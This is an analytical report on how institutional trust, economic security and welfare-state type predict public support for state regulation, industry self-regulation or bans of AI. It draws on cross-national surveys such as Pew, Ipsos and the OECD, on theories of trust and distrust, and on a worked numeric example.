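# How institutional trust and economic security predict support for different models of AI regulation

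## The question, the terms and the surveys

Public-opinion research on AI regulation studies whether people want artificial intelligence (AI) to be regulated, by whom, and how strictly. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, the oldest of them from 2014. Most of these studies are polls that report the share of a population holding some view. A smaller body of work tries to explain why people's answers differ, and it takes most of its explanations from older research on trust in institutions and the politics of the welfare state.

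The question here is whether those explanations carry over to AI. Do people who trust their government want it to regulate AI? Do people who fear for their jobs want AI banned, or would they prefer something else, such as better unemployment benefits? And does it matter whether they live in Denmark or the United States?

The answer is not obvious, because large majorities want AI regulated and yet have little faith in anyone who might do it. Dreksler and colleagues cite an international survey from October 2022 in which 71% of people rejected the statement that AI regulation is not needed. They also cite polls from 2023 in which 82% of US voters agreed that tech executives cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, while 68% of UK adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI. For someone who holds both kinds of distrust, the reasons pull in opposite directions.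 Distrust of companies is a reason to want the state to step in, and distrust of the state is a reason to doubt that this would help. (The 82% and the 68% come from different countries, so nobody can work out from them how many people hold both.)

### What counts as regulation

State regulation means binding rules on AI that public authorities, national or international, make and enforce. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the best-known example. The Act classifies software that ranks job applicants as "high-risk". A company may sell such software, but it must manage the risks, document how the software works and make human oversight possible. Authorities can fine companies that fail to do this.

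Industry self-regulation means rules that AI companies write and enforce for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The British and South Korean governments secured these promises, but no authority can punish a company for breaking them.

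A ban legally prohibits an AI system, a use of AI or a line of development, rather than setting conditions on it. The AI Act contains several bans, including one on employers using AI to infer their staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act supplies the example for two of the models, which suggests that the scheme mixes two scales: who makes the rule, and whether the rule sets conditions or forbids outright. Only a state can impose a ban, so a ban is not an alternative to the state in the way that self-regulation is. A questionnaire that lists "government regulation", "self-regulation" and "a ban" as rival options has no good answer for a person who wants the government to forbid emotion recognition at work and set conditions on everything else, which is roughly what the EU has done. The first scale also has intermediate options. Under co-regulation, companies and public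 authorities share the work, for instance when industry helps write technical standards and a law then gives them force.

Demand for regulation is how strongly a person thinks AI should be regulated, and choice of regulator is whom that person would prefer to do it if someone does. Survey questions often combine the two. Asking whether people agree that AI regulation "is not needed" measures only demand. Asking whether the government is doing too little to regulate AI measures both, because the wording presupposes that regulating is the government's job. In a 2023 poll, 60% of UK respondents answered "too little", but some of them may have wanted an independent or international body to do more.

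In the October 2022 survey, 67% of people thought that government and existing regulators should regulate AI, 64% thought that industry should, and 70% favoured co-regulation. The shares add up to far more than 100%, so many people evidently endorsed more than one option. A question like this shows which options people would accept, but researchers have to make them choose one to learn which they prefer.

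The distinction matters because a predictor can be related to demand, to choice, to both or to neither. If trust in government is related only to choice, then after a collapse of trust people would want rules as much as before but would want someone else to write them. If trust is related to demand, the collapse would also change how much they want rules.

### Trust

Institutional trust is confidence in institutions such as government, courts or companies. Where no institution is named, the term means trust in institutions in general. The standard measure in Europe comes from the European Social Survey (2026), an academic survey that has run every two years since 2002. Respondents rate their national parliament, political parties and politicians from 0 (no trust at all) to 10 (complete trust), and average ratings are below 5 in most countries (Fitzgerald, 2024).

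Trust in government to regulate AI is narrower than general trust in government, and a person can have either one without the other. Someone may think the government honest and well-meaning but doubt that it understands machine learning. Someone else may despise the politicians in office and still rely on the regulators who approve medicines and aircraft. Doubts about competence are common. Dreksler and colleagues report that 63% of people in the United States and 66% in the United Kingdom believed that government regulators do not understand emerging technologies well enough to regulate them. A general trust score of 4 out of 10 could come from a person who doubts the government's motives or from one who doubts its expertise, and these two people seem likely to want different things.

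Trust in AI companies is confidence that the firms building AI will do so responsibly. In a 2023 poll, only 18% of UK adults had this confidence. Trust in AI companies differs from trust in business generally and from trust in AI systems, which is the belief that their output, such as a chatbot's answer or a medical algorithm's diagnosis, is reliable. A person can rely on a company's product every day and still want the company strictly supervised, as people do with banks.

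### Economic security

Economic security is how well protected a person's livelihood is. Its objective side is what a researcher could in principle check, chiefly income and type of job contract. Its subjective side is what the person fears, above all losing work.

Objective and subjective economic security only partly match in the case of AI, so low earners on temporary contracts are not necessarily the most worried. CRONOS-3 is a panel that grew out of the European Social Survey, whose members answer questionnaires online or on paper. CESSDA (2026), a consortium of European data archives, summarises a report on the panel's AI questions by Marz and Abendroth (2026), in *Topline Results*. In that summary, between 38% and 47% of respondents, depending on the group, saw a risk to jobs from AI, and the highly educated were among the most likely to do so. Education usually brings higher pay and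 steadier contracts, so a study that measures only income would count many of these worried people as secure.

Fear for one's own job also differs from fear about jobs in general. In May 2023, 64% of UK adults expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they create, but only 14% worried about their current job and 22% about their future career. The first figure is a forecast about the economy, so only the other two measure subjective economic security. CESSDA's summary of the CRONOS-3 question is inconsistent, describing it in one place as about respondents' own jobs and in another as about jobs in their field. These fears can differ, since an accountant may expect AI to reduce the number of accounting jobs and still feel secure in their own.

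### Welfare-state types

Researchers consider the welfare state because how frightening it is to lose a job depends partly on what the state does next. The usual classification of welfare states goes back to *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990), by the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen. He compared eighteen rich countries, mainly on "decommodification", the degree to which people can keep up a decent standard of living without selling their labour. He scored it by how much of a wage pensions, sickness pay and unemployment benefits replace, how long a person must contribute before drawing them, and how much of the population they cover.

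He found three clusters of welfare states. In social democratic ones, such as Sweden and Denmark, benefits are generous and go to everyone. In conservative ones, of which Germany is the typical example, social insurance benefits depend on a person's past job and earnings, which preserves differences in status. In liberal ones, such as the United States, the state offers modest help, mostly to the poor, and leaves the rest to the market.

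The political scientist Maurizio Ferrera argued in 1996 that Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece form another type, the Southern European, with good pensions for people who have held stable jobs, little support for everyone else and heavy reliance on the family. Other researchers added a post-socialist type for Poland, Hungary and their neighbours, which combine social insurance with lower spending and remnants of the universal provision of the communist period.

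These are ideal types, and real countries fit them loosely. Britain usually counts as liberal, but its health service is free to every resident. The scheme describes rich countries and their neighbours, so it is of little use for India, Kenya or Indonesia, all of which appear in some of the surveys on AI.

### What the surveys measure

To settle the question, a researcher would want a single survey that covers many countries and includes everything defined above. Six candidates stand out. Two are the European Social Survey and its panel. A third is *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), a special edition of Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, runs *Risks that Matter*, which covers social and economic worries, and a separate survey on trust in public institutions. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation,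 runs yearly surveys of global attitudes.

| Survey | Recent wave and reach | Trust items | Economic items | AI items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Social Survey | Round 12, 2025–26; about 30 European countries | Parliament, parties, politicians; other people | Income, education, occupation | No AI module |
| CRONOS-3 panel | Five waves, 2024–25; 11 European countries | Scientists; political trust through a link to the main survey | Job at risk from AI; views on income and welfare | Skills, use, comfort with AI at work |
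| Eurobarometer on AI and work | 2024; 27 EU countries | In a different Eurobarometer series | Occupation, trouble paying bills | Effects on jobs; rules on digital technology at work |
| OECD *Risks that Matter* | 2024; 27 countries | Confidence in access to public benefits | Income, worry about losing work | Fear of replacement by AI; support for robot taxes |
| OECD trust survey | 2023; 30 countries | National government, parliament, courts, civil service | Worry about household finances | Whether government would regulate new technology such as AI appropriately |
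| Pew global attitudes | Spring 2025; 25 countries | Own country, EU, US and China to regulate AI | Income, view of the national economy | Awareness; concern and excitement |

Based on their organisers' descriptions, none of the six surveys includes all the predictors or lets people choose between state regulation, industry self-regulation and a ban.

The European Social Survey is the most disappointing case because it measures trust well but has no module on AI. Each round has a fixed core and two rotating modules, which covered health inequalities and gender in Round 11 and cover wellbeing and attitudes to immigrants and refugees in Round 12. The new core questionnaire also covers climate change. Round 12 is also harder to compare with earlier rounds. *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026), from the British research funder ESRC, describes it as a "bridge"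 wave, in which interviewers question half the sample face to face and the other half fill in the questionnaire online or on paper. People often answer differently when no interviewer is present, so a shift in trust between Rounds 11 and 12 may partly reflect the new method.

CRONOS-3 comes closer. According to CESSDA's *I4NG releases new CRONOS-3 panel survey data* (2025), its members had all taken part in Round 10 or 11 of the European Social Survey, between 2020 and 2024, and were asked 90 questions in each wave. Researchers can merge the panel answers with the same person's answers to the main survey, so they can compare, for example, a Finn's trust in parliament with that person's fear that AI will eliminate jobs. The trust score may be several years older than the answer about AI, which is a weakness if trust has changed since. It is also a small advantage, because an opinion about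 AI given in 2025 cannot have influenced a trust rating given in 2021.

The AI questions don't seem to cover the outcome, support for regulation. CESSDA's account of them mentions skills, use, comfort and job risk, but not regulation. Between 40% and 55% of respondents accepted AI for tasks such as administrative support and training, and far fewer accepted it for hiring decisions or monitoring employees. But these answers don't measure support for regulation, because many people disapprove of things they would leave legal.

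The same panel has better questions about climate change. In the first-wave questionnaire of the European Social Survey's *CRONOS 3*, respondents rate from 0 to 10 how far reducing climate change is their own responsibility, the government's, and that of business and industry. They then say whether they favour higher taxes on fossil fuels, subsidies for renewable energy, and a law banning the sale of the least efficient household appliances. If they were about AI instead, these questions would cover most of what a study of regulation models needs, namely state responsibility, industry responsibility, and a ban. Respondents also rate how responsible governments are for the unemployed and for reducing income differences.

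Each of the other surveys covers only part of the question. Pew asked directly about trust to regulate AI, but only about governments and the EU, not companies. The OECD trust survey measures general trust and includes an item close to trust in government to regulate AI, but it doesn't ask about other possible regulators. *Risks that Matter* covers economic insecurity well, but the AI policies it asks about are mainly financial, such as a robot tax, which is a levy on firms that replace workers with machines. Eurobarometer asks for opinions on workplace rules, but its questions on trust in government are in separate surveys with different respondents.

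That last problem is general. Researchers cannot find out whether trusting people favour state regulation by taking trust from one survey and regulation from another, because the respondents are different people. They can match only national averages. Those who want to study individuals have therefore mostly run their own surveys in one country or a handful, which makes it hard to compare welfare states.

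### How to read the results

Many of these studies report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who do not. If 71% want AI regulated, the odds are 71 to 29, or about 2.45. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference.

Suppose that 71% of people with secure jobs want AI regulated, and that a study finds an odds ratio of 2 for people with insecure jobs. The odds are 71 / 29 = 2.45 in the secure group, so they are 2 × 2.45 = 4.9 in the insecure group. Dividing odds by themselves plus one converts them to a share, so 4.9 / 5.9 = 83% of the insecure group want regulation. An odds ratio of 2 is a difference of 12 percentage points here, far less than a doubling of the share. The difference depends on the starting share, since the same odds ratio leads from 20% to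 33% but from 95% only to 97%.

For a predictor measured on a scale, such as trust from 0 to 10, the odds ratio usually refers to a one-point increase, and the ratios for successive points multiply. An odds ratio of only 1.1 per point becomes 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6, over ten points. If support is 50% at the bottom of the scale, that corresponds to 72% at the top.

Studies normally obtain these figures from a regression, an equation that predicts the answer from several characteristics at once:

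ln(odds of support) = a + b₁ × trust + b₂ × job insecurity + b₃ × education + …

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and e^b₁ is the odds ratio for a one-point increase in trust. The other terms are the controls. Educated people may be both more trusting and more supportive of regulation, in which case trusting people would favour regulation more even if trust had no effect. With education in the equation, b₁ measures how support differs with trust among people of similar education.

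Controls can only account for what the researcher has measured, and they can also distort the results. Suppose losing a job makes people want AI regulated because it makes them see AI as dangerous. A researcher who controls for perceived danger will then find that insecurity has little effect, because the control removes the part of the effect that runs through perceived danger. Odds ratios also tend to move away from 1 when researchers add a control that predicts the answer well, even if it is unrelated to trust, so it is risky to compare odds ratios from equations with different controls. Controls also can't show whether trust affects support for regulation or the reverse, since a person who approves of a new AI law may come to trust the government more because of it.

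When a survey spans several countries, researchers often add country effects, which give each country its own starting level, a. The estimate for trust then rests only on comparisons between people in the same country, so overall differences between Danes and Hungarians no longer affect it. However, anything shared by everyone in a country also drops out of the calculation, including its welfare-state type. Researchers can still test whether job insecurity predicts support for regulation more strongly in liberal countries than in social democratic ones, but they cannot estimate whether people in liberal countries want more regulation overall.

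For that comparison, the relevant sample size is the number of countries, not the number of respondents. CRONOS-3 covers eleven countries, usually classified as four post-socialist (Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia), three conservative (Austria, Belgium and France), two social democratic (Finland and Iceland), one Southern European (Portugal) and one liberal (the United Kingdom). With only one liberal country in this survey, no statistical method could separate the effect of a liberal welfare state from anything else peculiar to Britain.

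A pattern between countries also may not hold between individuals, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less often literate than the native-born. Immigrants had settled in states where literacy was already high.

The same thing could easily happen with trust and AI regulation. Suppose that in one country 80% of people trust the government, and that 55% of those who trust it want state regulation of AI, compared with 65% of those who do not. In a second country, 30% trust the government, and the corresponding figures are 35% and 45%. Overall support is higher in the more trusting country, at 57% compared with 42%, but within each country support is ten points lower among people who trust the government. A researcher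 who had only the national averages, which are all that matching Pew's data with the OECD's would provide, would get the sign of the relationship between individuals' trust and their support for regulation wrong.

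## What theories of trust, risk and welfare predict

Theorists disagree about whether trust should increase or reduce support for AI regulation. Many political scientists hold that people who trust their government let it act, so those with more trust should be more likely to support state regulation of AI. Some economists hold that people call for regulation because they trust nobody, so the most distrustful citizens should support it most. Both views predate the public debate about AI, and researchers have applied them to it with little change.

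### Trust as a reason to accept rules

Few people can judge a law on AI by its contents, because they would need to know what the technology can do, what the rules would cost and whether officials could enforce them. Most use a shortcut and ask themselves whether they trust the government. Those who do will tend to accept the risk that the policy fails. Devine (2024), in *Does Political Trust Matter?*, describes this shortcut as the central idea in research on trust and policy preferences. According to that research, trust should matter only when a policy requires people to sacrifice money or principle, and only on issues they care about.

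*Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending* (Rudolph and Evans, 2005) provided early evidence that trust matters more when supporting a policy requires a sacrifice. Trust affected support for public spending more among American conservatives, who dislike such spending on principle, than among liberals. If the same holds for AI rules, trust should have little effect on the views of the many people who would lose nothing noticeable under them. It should have more effect on the views of a free-market conservative, or of a programmer who relies on AI tools and fears losing them.

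Most of the hypotheses in AI surveys come from this tradition. König, Wurster and Siewert (2023), in *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences*, expected Germans with little trust in government and parliament to prefer voluntary measures, or none, over binding law. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, expected Americans who trust the government to show more support for both slowing AI development and banning some systems, because trusting people also accept more burdensome environmental policies.

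Strictly, though, the theory links trust to accepting whatever the government does, and governments do not always want to regulate. Rudolph's *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts* (2009) applied it to the opposite kind of policy and found that trust raised support for tax cuts, but only among liberals. By the same reasoning, people who trust a government that opposes AI rules may come to want fewer of them. The relationship between trust and support for rules could therefore differ between countries and even reverse after an election.

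It is also uncertain whether trust affects people's policy preferences. Devine pooled 61 studies and found mostly weak to moderate links between trust and what people want or do, but about 77% of the data came from surveys that observed people only once. *Political trust and redistribution preferences* (Devine, 2024) used four British experiments and 19 years of Swiss panel data, and found that changes in trust had no appreciable effect on support for redistribution, even though trusting people consistently supported it more. Some stable trait may explain both attitudes. Devine (2026) asks in conference slides whether the effect depends on what people trust the government to do. If it does, trust in the government to regulate AI should be a better predictor than general trust.

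### Distrust as a reason to demand rules

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) presents a model to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government. In the model, everyone grows up either civic or uncivic, which roughly means considerate or not. Each person can then start a business whose output is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A business with an uncivic owner also does harm e to society, for example through pollution. Because e is greater than 1, the harm always exceeds the output.

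In one model, citizens vote on whether officials should control who may open a business. The officials come from the same population as everyone else and cannot tell civic applicants from uncivic ones. Civic officials therefore refuse everybody, while uncivic officials sell permits. Civic applicants refuse to pay bribes, and uncivic applicants pay a bribe of size b only if they expect to produce more than b, which is true of a share 1 − b of them. An uncivic official's income is therefore proportional to b(1 − b), which is highest when b = 1/2.

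Regulation of this kind admits only harmful businesses, since the only people who get in are uncivic applicants who met an uncivic official. Voters may still prefer it. If α is the share of civic people, average welfare (leaving out one negligible term) is:

without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − α)e

with regulation: ½(1 − α)² × (3/4 − e)

The 3/4 is the average output of the businesses that pay the bribe, and ½(1 − α)² is the share of people who get in. If e = 1.2 and everyone is uncivic, welfare is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 without regulation and 0.5 × (0.75 − 1.2) = −0.225 with it. Corrupt regulation still leaves welfare negative, but it keeps out half of the harmful businesses and admits the more productive half. With this value of e, voters choose regulation whenever fewer than about 54% of people are civic.

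In the model, a complete ban on private business would have a value of 0, which is better still in the uncivic society. Aghion and colleagues assume that a market economy cannot go that far, but note that citizens of the uncivic society would want to move in that direction. This is the closest thing in the older literature to a theory of why people want bans.

In the model, regulation also produces distrust. When permits can be bought with bribes, uncivic people do better because they can buy permits as applicants and collect bribes as officials. Without regulation, civic people do slightly better. A society therefore settles into one of two stable states, either trust with few rules or distrust with many.

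Aghion and colleagues combined the World Values Survey with data on the steps required to open a business legally. Across 57 countries, distrust of other people accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps (on a logarithmic scale). The pattern did not hold among poor countries alone.

Comparisons between people in the same country are a better guide to individuals. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-point scale between people providing for themselves and the government taking more responsibility. Those who said one must be careful with other people were 0.16 points closer to the government end than those who said most people can be trusted. Those with no confidence in major companies were 0.20 points closer than everyone else. The difference for those with no confidence in civil servants was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

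These differences are small, and the question is closer to welfare than to rules for companies. The result for civil servants is ambiguous. It fits the model, in which people want state control while knowing that officials are corrupt, but it fits equally well with the idea that people's opinion of officials is unrelated to how much government they want. A 2006 survey of post-communist countries supports the model slightly more. There, people who distrusted the government were about 3 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy to a market one, and people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 points more likely.

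### Trust in companies

Distrust of strangers could extend to officials, to businesspeople or to both. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, therefore measured confidence in the state and in major companies separately, for more than 100,000 people in 37 mostly rich countries. They scored support for government intervention from 0 to 1. Other things equal, people with the highest confidence in companies scored 0.093 lower than people with none. People with the highest confidence in the state scored 0.022 higher than people with none, a difference that was only borderline significant. Among people who distrusted strangers, those with more confidence in companies than in the state wanted less intervention than those with more confidence in the state. So distrust of other people does not always lead to a demand for regulation.

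*Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government…* (Czeglédi, 2022) repeated the analysis separately for 289 national surveys from 113 countries. Confidence in companies lowered the demand for intervention on average in every wave of the survey. The effect was stronger in individualist cultures, so confidence in companies would be a better predictor in the United States than in Germany. The average effect of confidence in government was close to zero.

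Czeglédi explains the contrast by arguing that people compare real companies with an ideal government and forget that regulation can fail too, a mistake economists call the nirvana fallacy. If they weighed market failures against government failures, the two kinds of trust would have mirror-image effects. The fallacy would help explain how, in 2023, most UK adults could doubt their government's ability to regulate AI while most respondents in another UK poll said it was regulating too little.

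Czeglédi's average effect is near zero, but the effect varies widely between surveys. Confidence in government had a statistically significant effect in 123 of the 289 surveys, compared with about 14 expected by chance. It raised the demand for intervention in 57 and lowered it in 66. Trust in government seems to matter in many countries, but in opposite directions, as one would expect if each of the rival theories were right in some places. The difference in direction may also reflect which party was in power.

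The theories agree about the effect of trust in companies, and so do the AI researchers. König and colleagues expected people who distrust technology companies to prefer binding law to voluntary measures, because voluntary measures depend on companies keeping their promises. Bullock and colleagues expected trust in AI companies to lower support for slowing or banning AI.

### Economic security

Workers who expect AI to take their jobs can ask the government to preserve those jobs or to compensate them, for example with higher unemployment benefits or a basic income. The demand for compensation follows from a standard argument in political economy, which the political scientists Torben Iversen and David Soskice set out in 2001. Workers whose skills are useful only in one firm or industry have the most to lose from dismissal, so they want the most generous social insurance.

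People who want to keep their jobs are asking for protection, through bans on replacing staff, limits on how fast firms may automate, or taxes that make machines more expensive. They have reason to prefer protection to benefits, which replace only part of a wage, often come with conditions, and do not replace the status or company of colleagues that a job provides.

Insecure workers may want protection from automation or higher benefits, but only the first is a demand for AI regulation. If a survey finds that these workers support AI rules no more than other people do, insecurity may still affect their politics by making them want higher benefits. Support for a robot tax does not show which of the two people want, because the tax both discourages automation and raises money that could pay for benefits.

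Both arguments assume that people see AI as the threat. A warehouse worker on a temporary contract may see AI as a problem for office staff, and worry instead about their landlord and temp agency. Low income or an insecure contract would then not predict views on AI policy, while fear of being replaced by AI might still predict them well.

### Welfare-state types

Welfare states may reduce the demand for protection. The political scientist John Ruggie argued in 1982 that Western governments could keep trade open after the Second World War because they also shielded their citizens from its effects. Applied to AI, his argument implies that people with good unemployment benefits have less to fear from automation and less reason to want it restricted, so Danes should be more relaxed about it than Americans.

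Habit could have the opposite effect, since people who are used to the state managing the economy may expect it to manage AI too. In surveys from the 1990s that Aghion and colleagues use, about 92% of Russians and 82% of East Germans wanted the government to control wages by law, which looks like an after-effect of communism. Fewer than half of respondents in the Nordic countries agreed, even though those countries have generous welfare states. The Nordic countries also make it easy to open a business. People can evidently get used to the state insuring them without wanting it to control companies, so habit is a better argument for post-socialist countries than for social democratic ones.

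The countries with the most generous welfare states are also among the most trusting. Pitlik and Kouba cite research arguing that trust makes a large welfare state affordable by reducing cheating on taxes and benefits. If Swedes turn out to want different AI rules from Americans, the reason could be trust as easily as benefits.

### A worked example

The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Let H be the harm that a person expects from unregulated AI, t the share of it that they think state rules would prevent, and s the share that they think self-regulation would prevent. Trust in the state, in its honesty as well as its competence, enters through t, and trust in companies enters through s. Each option also has a cost, which is 1 for state rules, 0.2 for self-regulation and 6 for a ban, because a ban gives up the benefits of the technology. The options are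 then worth:

state regulation: tH − 1

industry self-regulation: sH − 0.2

ban: H − 6

Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* proposes similar factors, namely the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and the alternatives to government. The next example holds s at 0.3 and lowers trust in the state, t, from 0.6 to 0.3, first for a very worried person and then for a less worried one.

| H | t | State regulation | Self-regulation | Ban | Preferred option |
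|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | State regulation |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | Ban |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | −1.0 | State regulation |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −1.0 | Self-regulation |

If two people lose trust in the state, both give up on state regulation, but the one who is worried about AI now wants a ban and the other would rather leave it to the companies. A survey that asked only about bans might find no effect of trust on average. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) offers a hint of such a split. It found that people in 68 democracies who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention, but it measured trust in other people, not in the state.

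The same sums can include the other predictors. If the worried person still trusts the state (t = 0.6) but comes to trust companies as much (s = 0.6), self-regulation is worth 5.8 and state rules are worth 5.0. Now suppose that t is 0.3 and that half of the H = 10 is fear of losing a job. If good welfare benefits halve this fear, H falls to 7.5, the ban is worth only 1.5, and self-regulation is worth the most, at 2.05. If living in a large welfare state has also taught the person to rely on public authorities, so that t is 0.6, state regulation is worth the most, at 3.5. The arguments from benefits and from habit can therefore both be right, because benefits reduce support for bans and habit raises support for state rules.

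So far the example has assumed that a ban enforces itself. In practice, officials have to inspect companies and punish violations, and a person who thinks officials are incompetent or corrupt is unlikely to expect them to do this well. Suppose a ban prevents only a share b of the harm, so that it is worth bH − 6, and the collapse of trust halves b from 1 to 0.5 as well as halving t. The worried person now values the ban at −1 and chooses self-regulation. Someone even more worried, with H = 15, preferred a ban while they trusted the state (9, against 8 for state rules). After the collapse, they choose self-regulation, which is worth 4.3, against 3.5 for state rules and 1.5 for the ban. Distrust of the state now lowers support for bans, as Bullock and colleagues expected.

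Which version is more realistic depends on the ban. Officials can more easily check whether a large data centre is running than whether a company has assessed its risks properly, so distrust may count against detailed rules more than against a simple prohibition. For the person with H = 10 and t = 0.3, a ban remains the best option as long as they expect it to prevent more than 88% of the harm.

### The predictions

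| Predictor | Reasoning | Demand for regulation | Choice of regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust in the state | People accept what a trusted government does | Higher if the government wants rules, lower if it does not | State regulation |
| Low trust in the state | A ban enforces itself | Little change | Ban if expected harm is great, otherwise self-regulation |
| Low trust in the state | A ban needs a trusted enforcer | Lower | Self-regulation or no rules |
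| Low trust in other people | Business is worse than corrupt government | Higher | State regulation or a ban |
| High trust in AI companies | Companies will behave well without the law | Lower | Self-regulation |
| Job insecurity | People want compensation | No change | No change |
| Job insecurity | People want their jobs protected | Higher | Ban, or state rules that slow or tax automation |
| Job insecurity | People do not see AI as the threat | No change | No change |
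| Generous welfare state | Benefits cushion the loss of a job | Lower | Fewer bans |
| Generous welfare state | People are used to state intervention | Higher | State regulation |

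## Opinion polls on who should regulate AI

Pollsters often ask people whom they trust to regulate AI but seldom ask whom they would choose. Most of the cross-national evidence is therefore about trust, and it only indirectly shows which regulator people would choose.

### Trust in governments

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on Pew's 25-country survey. Pew questioned 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in most of the others. It also surveyed 3,605 members of its American panel in late March. Pew asked respondents how much trust they had in the United States, China, the EU and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure.

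Across 25 countries, a median of 55% of people had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, compared with 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Trust in people's own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece.

In five of the nine EU countries in the survey, the share who trusted the EU was within a point of the share who trusted their own country. Perhaps many people see little difference between the two, since the AI Act is an EU law that national authorities help to enforce. In Greece, however, only 22% trusted their own country while 38% trusted the EU, so at least 16% trusted the EU but not Greece. Distrust of their government gives these people a reason to want a different public regulator, which a questionnaire that offers only "government", "industry" and "a ban" could easily miss.

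Opinions can also differ by party even where national totals are equal. In Hungary, 56% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 56% trusted the EU. But only 45% of people with a favourable view of Fidesz, then the governing party, trusted the EU, compared with 65% of those with an unfavourable view. Supporters of right-wing populist parties were less likely to trust the EU in all nine European countries for which Pew reports this comparison. The gap was widest in Germany, where 43% of people who liked the Alternative for Germany trusted the EU, compared with 78% of those who did not.

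Europeans who like right-wing populist parties generally trusted the United States more than other Europeans did. The split by ideology was similar. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% of people on the left. In the Netherlands, 61% of people on the right trusted the EU to do so, compared with 85% of people on the left.

Answers about who can be trusted to regulate AI seem to reflect people's general view of a country or bloc as much as any judgement about AI. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, the corresponding figures for the United States were 57% and 12%. It seems unlikely that many Turkish respondents had compared American and European AI policy.

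In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were also more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of the more excited group did, compared with 16% of the more concerned group. So the people with the most reason to want rules often have the least trust in their own state as a regulator. In the worked example above, a person who expects great harm and has little trust is the one who can come to favour a ban.

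### Whether trust follows the party in power

In the March 2025 survey, two months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. Pew includes independents who lean towards a party in that party's figures. One poll cannot show whether Republicans are generally more trusting on this subject or trusted the government because it was Republican.

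Pew Research Center has asked Americans a similar question under presidents of both parties, in 2024, when Joe Biden was in office, and in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 survey, which covered 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February. The figures by party come from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

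| Little or no confidence in… | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The parties switched places, as expected if trust follows the party in power, but distrust rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by only 9 among Republicans. Most Republicans still lacked confidence in a government led by their own party. Many Americans seem to doubt that any government can regulate AI well, and partisanship adds to that doubt.

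Democrats who want strict rules on AI may have lost confidence because the Trump administration set out to loosen them, not because the president was a Republican. Two presidencies are too few to separate these explanations. Pew's international results favour the partisan one, because supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people in most of the 25 countries, and those governments did not all have the same AI policy.

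Confidence in companies has also become partisan. The gap between the parties grew from one point in 2024 to twelve points in 2026, possibly because Democrats have come to see the technology industry as an ally of the president.

Party seems to matter much less for demand for regulation. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic survey, polled people in all 50 US states about federal regulation of AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 41% expected it not to go far enough and 27% expected it to go too far. Democrats were only slightly more likely than Republicans to say "not far enough" (45% to 40%). Democrats and Republicans therefore differ much less on whether the government will do enough than on whether it can regulate AI. In the United States, the relationship between trust in government and support for AI rules probably depends on who was president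 at the time of the survey.

### How far two polls agree

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025 and asked whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54% did. Trust was highest in four South-East Asian countries, Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%), and lowest in the United States (31%).

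Pew's figure for the United States in those weeks was 44%. The gap was wider in several other countries, though in Spain and Indonesia the two polls nearly agreed:

| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 65% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 76% |
| Germany | 70% | 49% |
| Canada | 64% | 40% |
| Hungary | 56% | 33% |
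| Spain | 55% | 55% |
| Poland | 53% | 61% |
| Italy | 37% | 50% |
| Argentina | 33% | 61% |

Across the 21 countries that both polls cover, the correlation between their figures is only 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without India and Indonesia, it is practically zero (−0.03). Pew finds Hungarians 23 points more trusting than Argentines, while Ipsos finds them 28 points less trusting.

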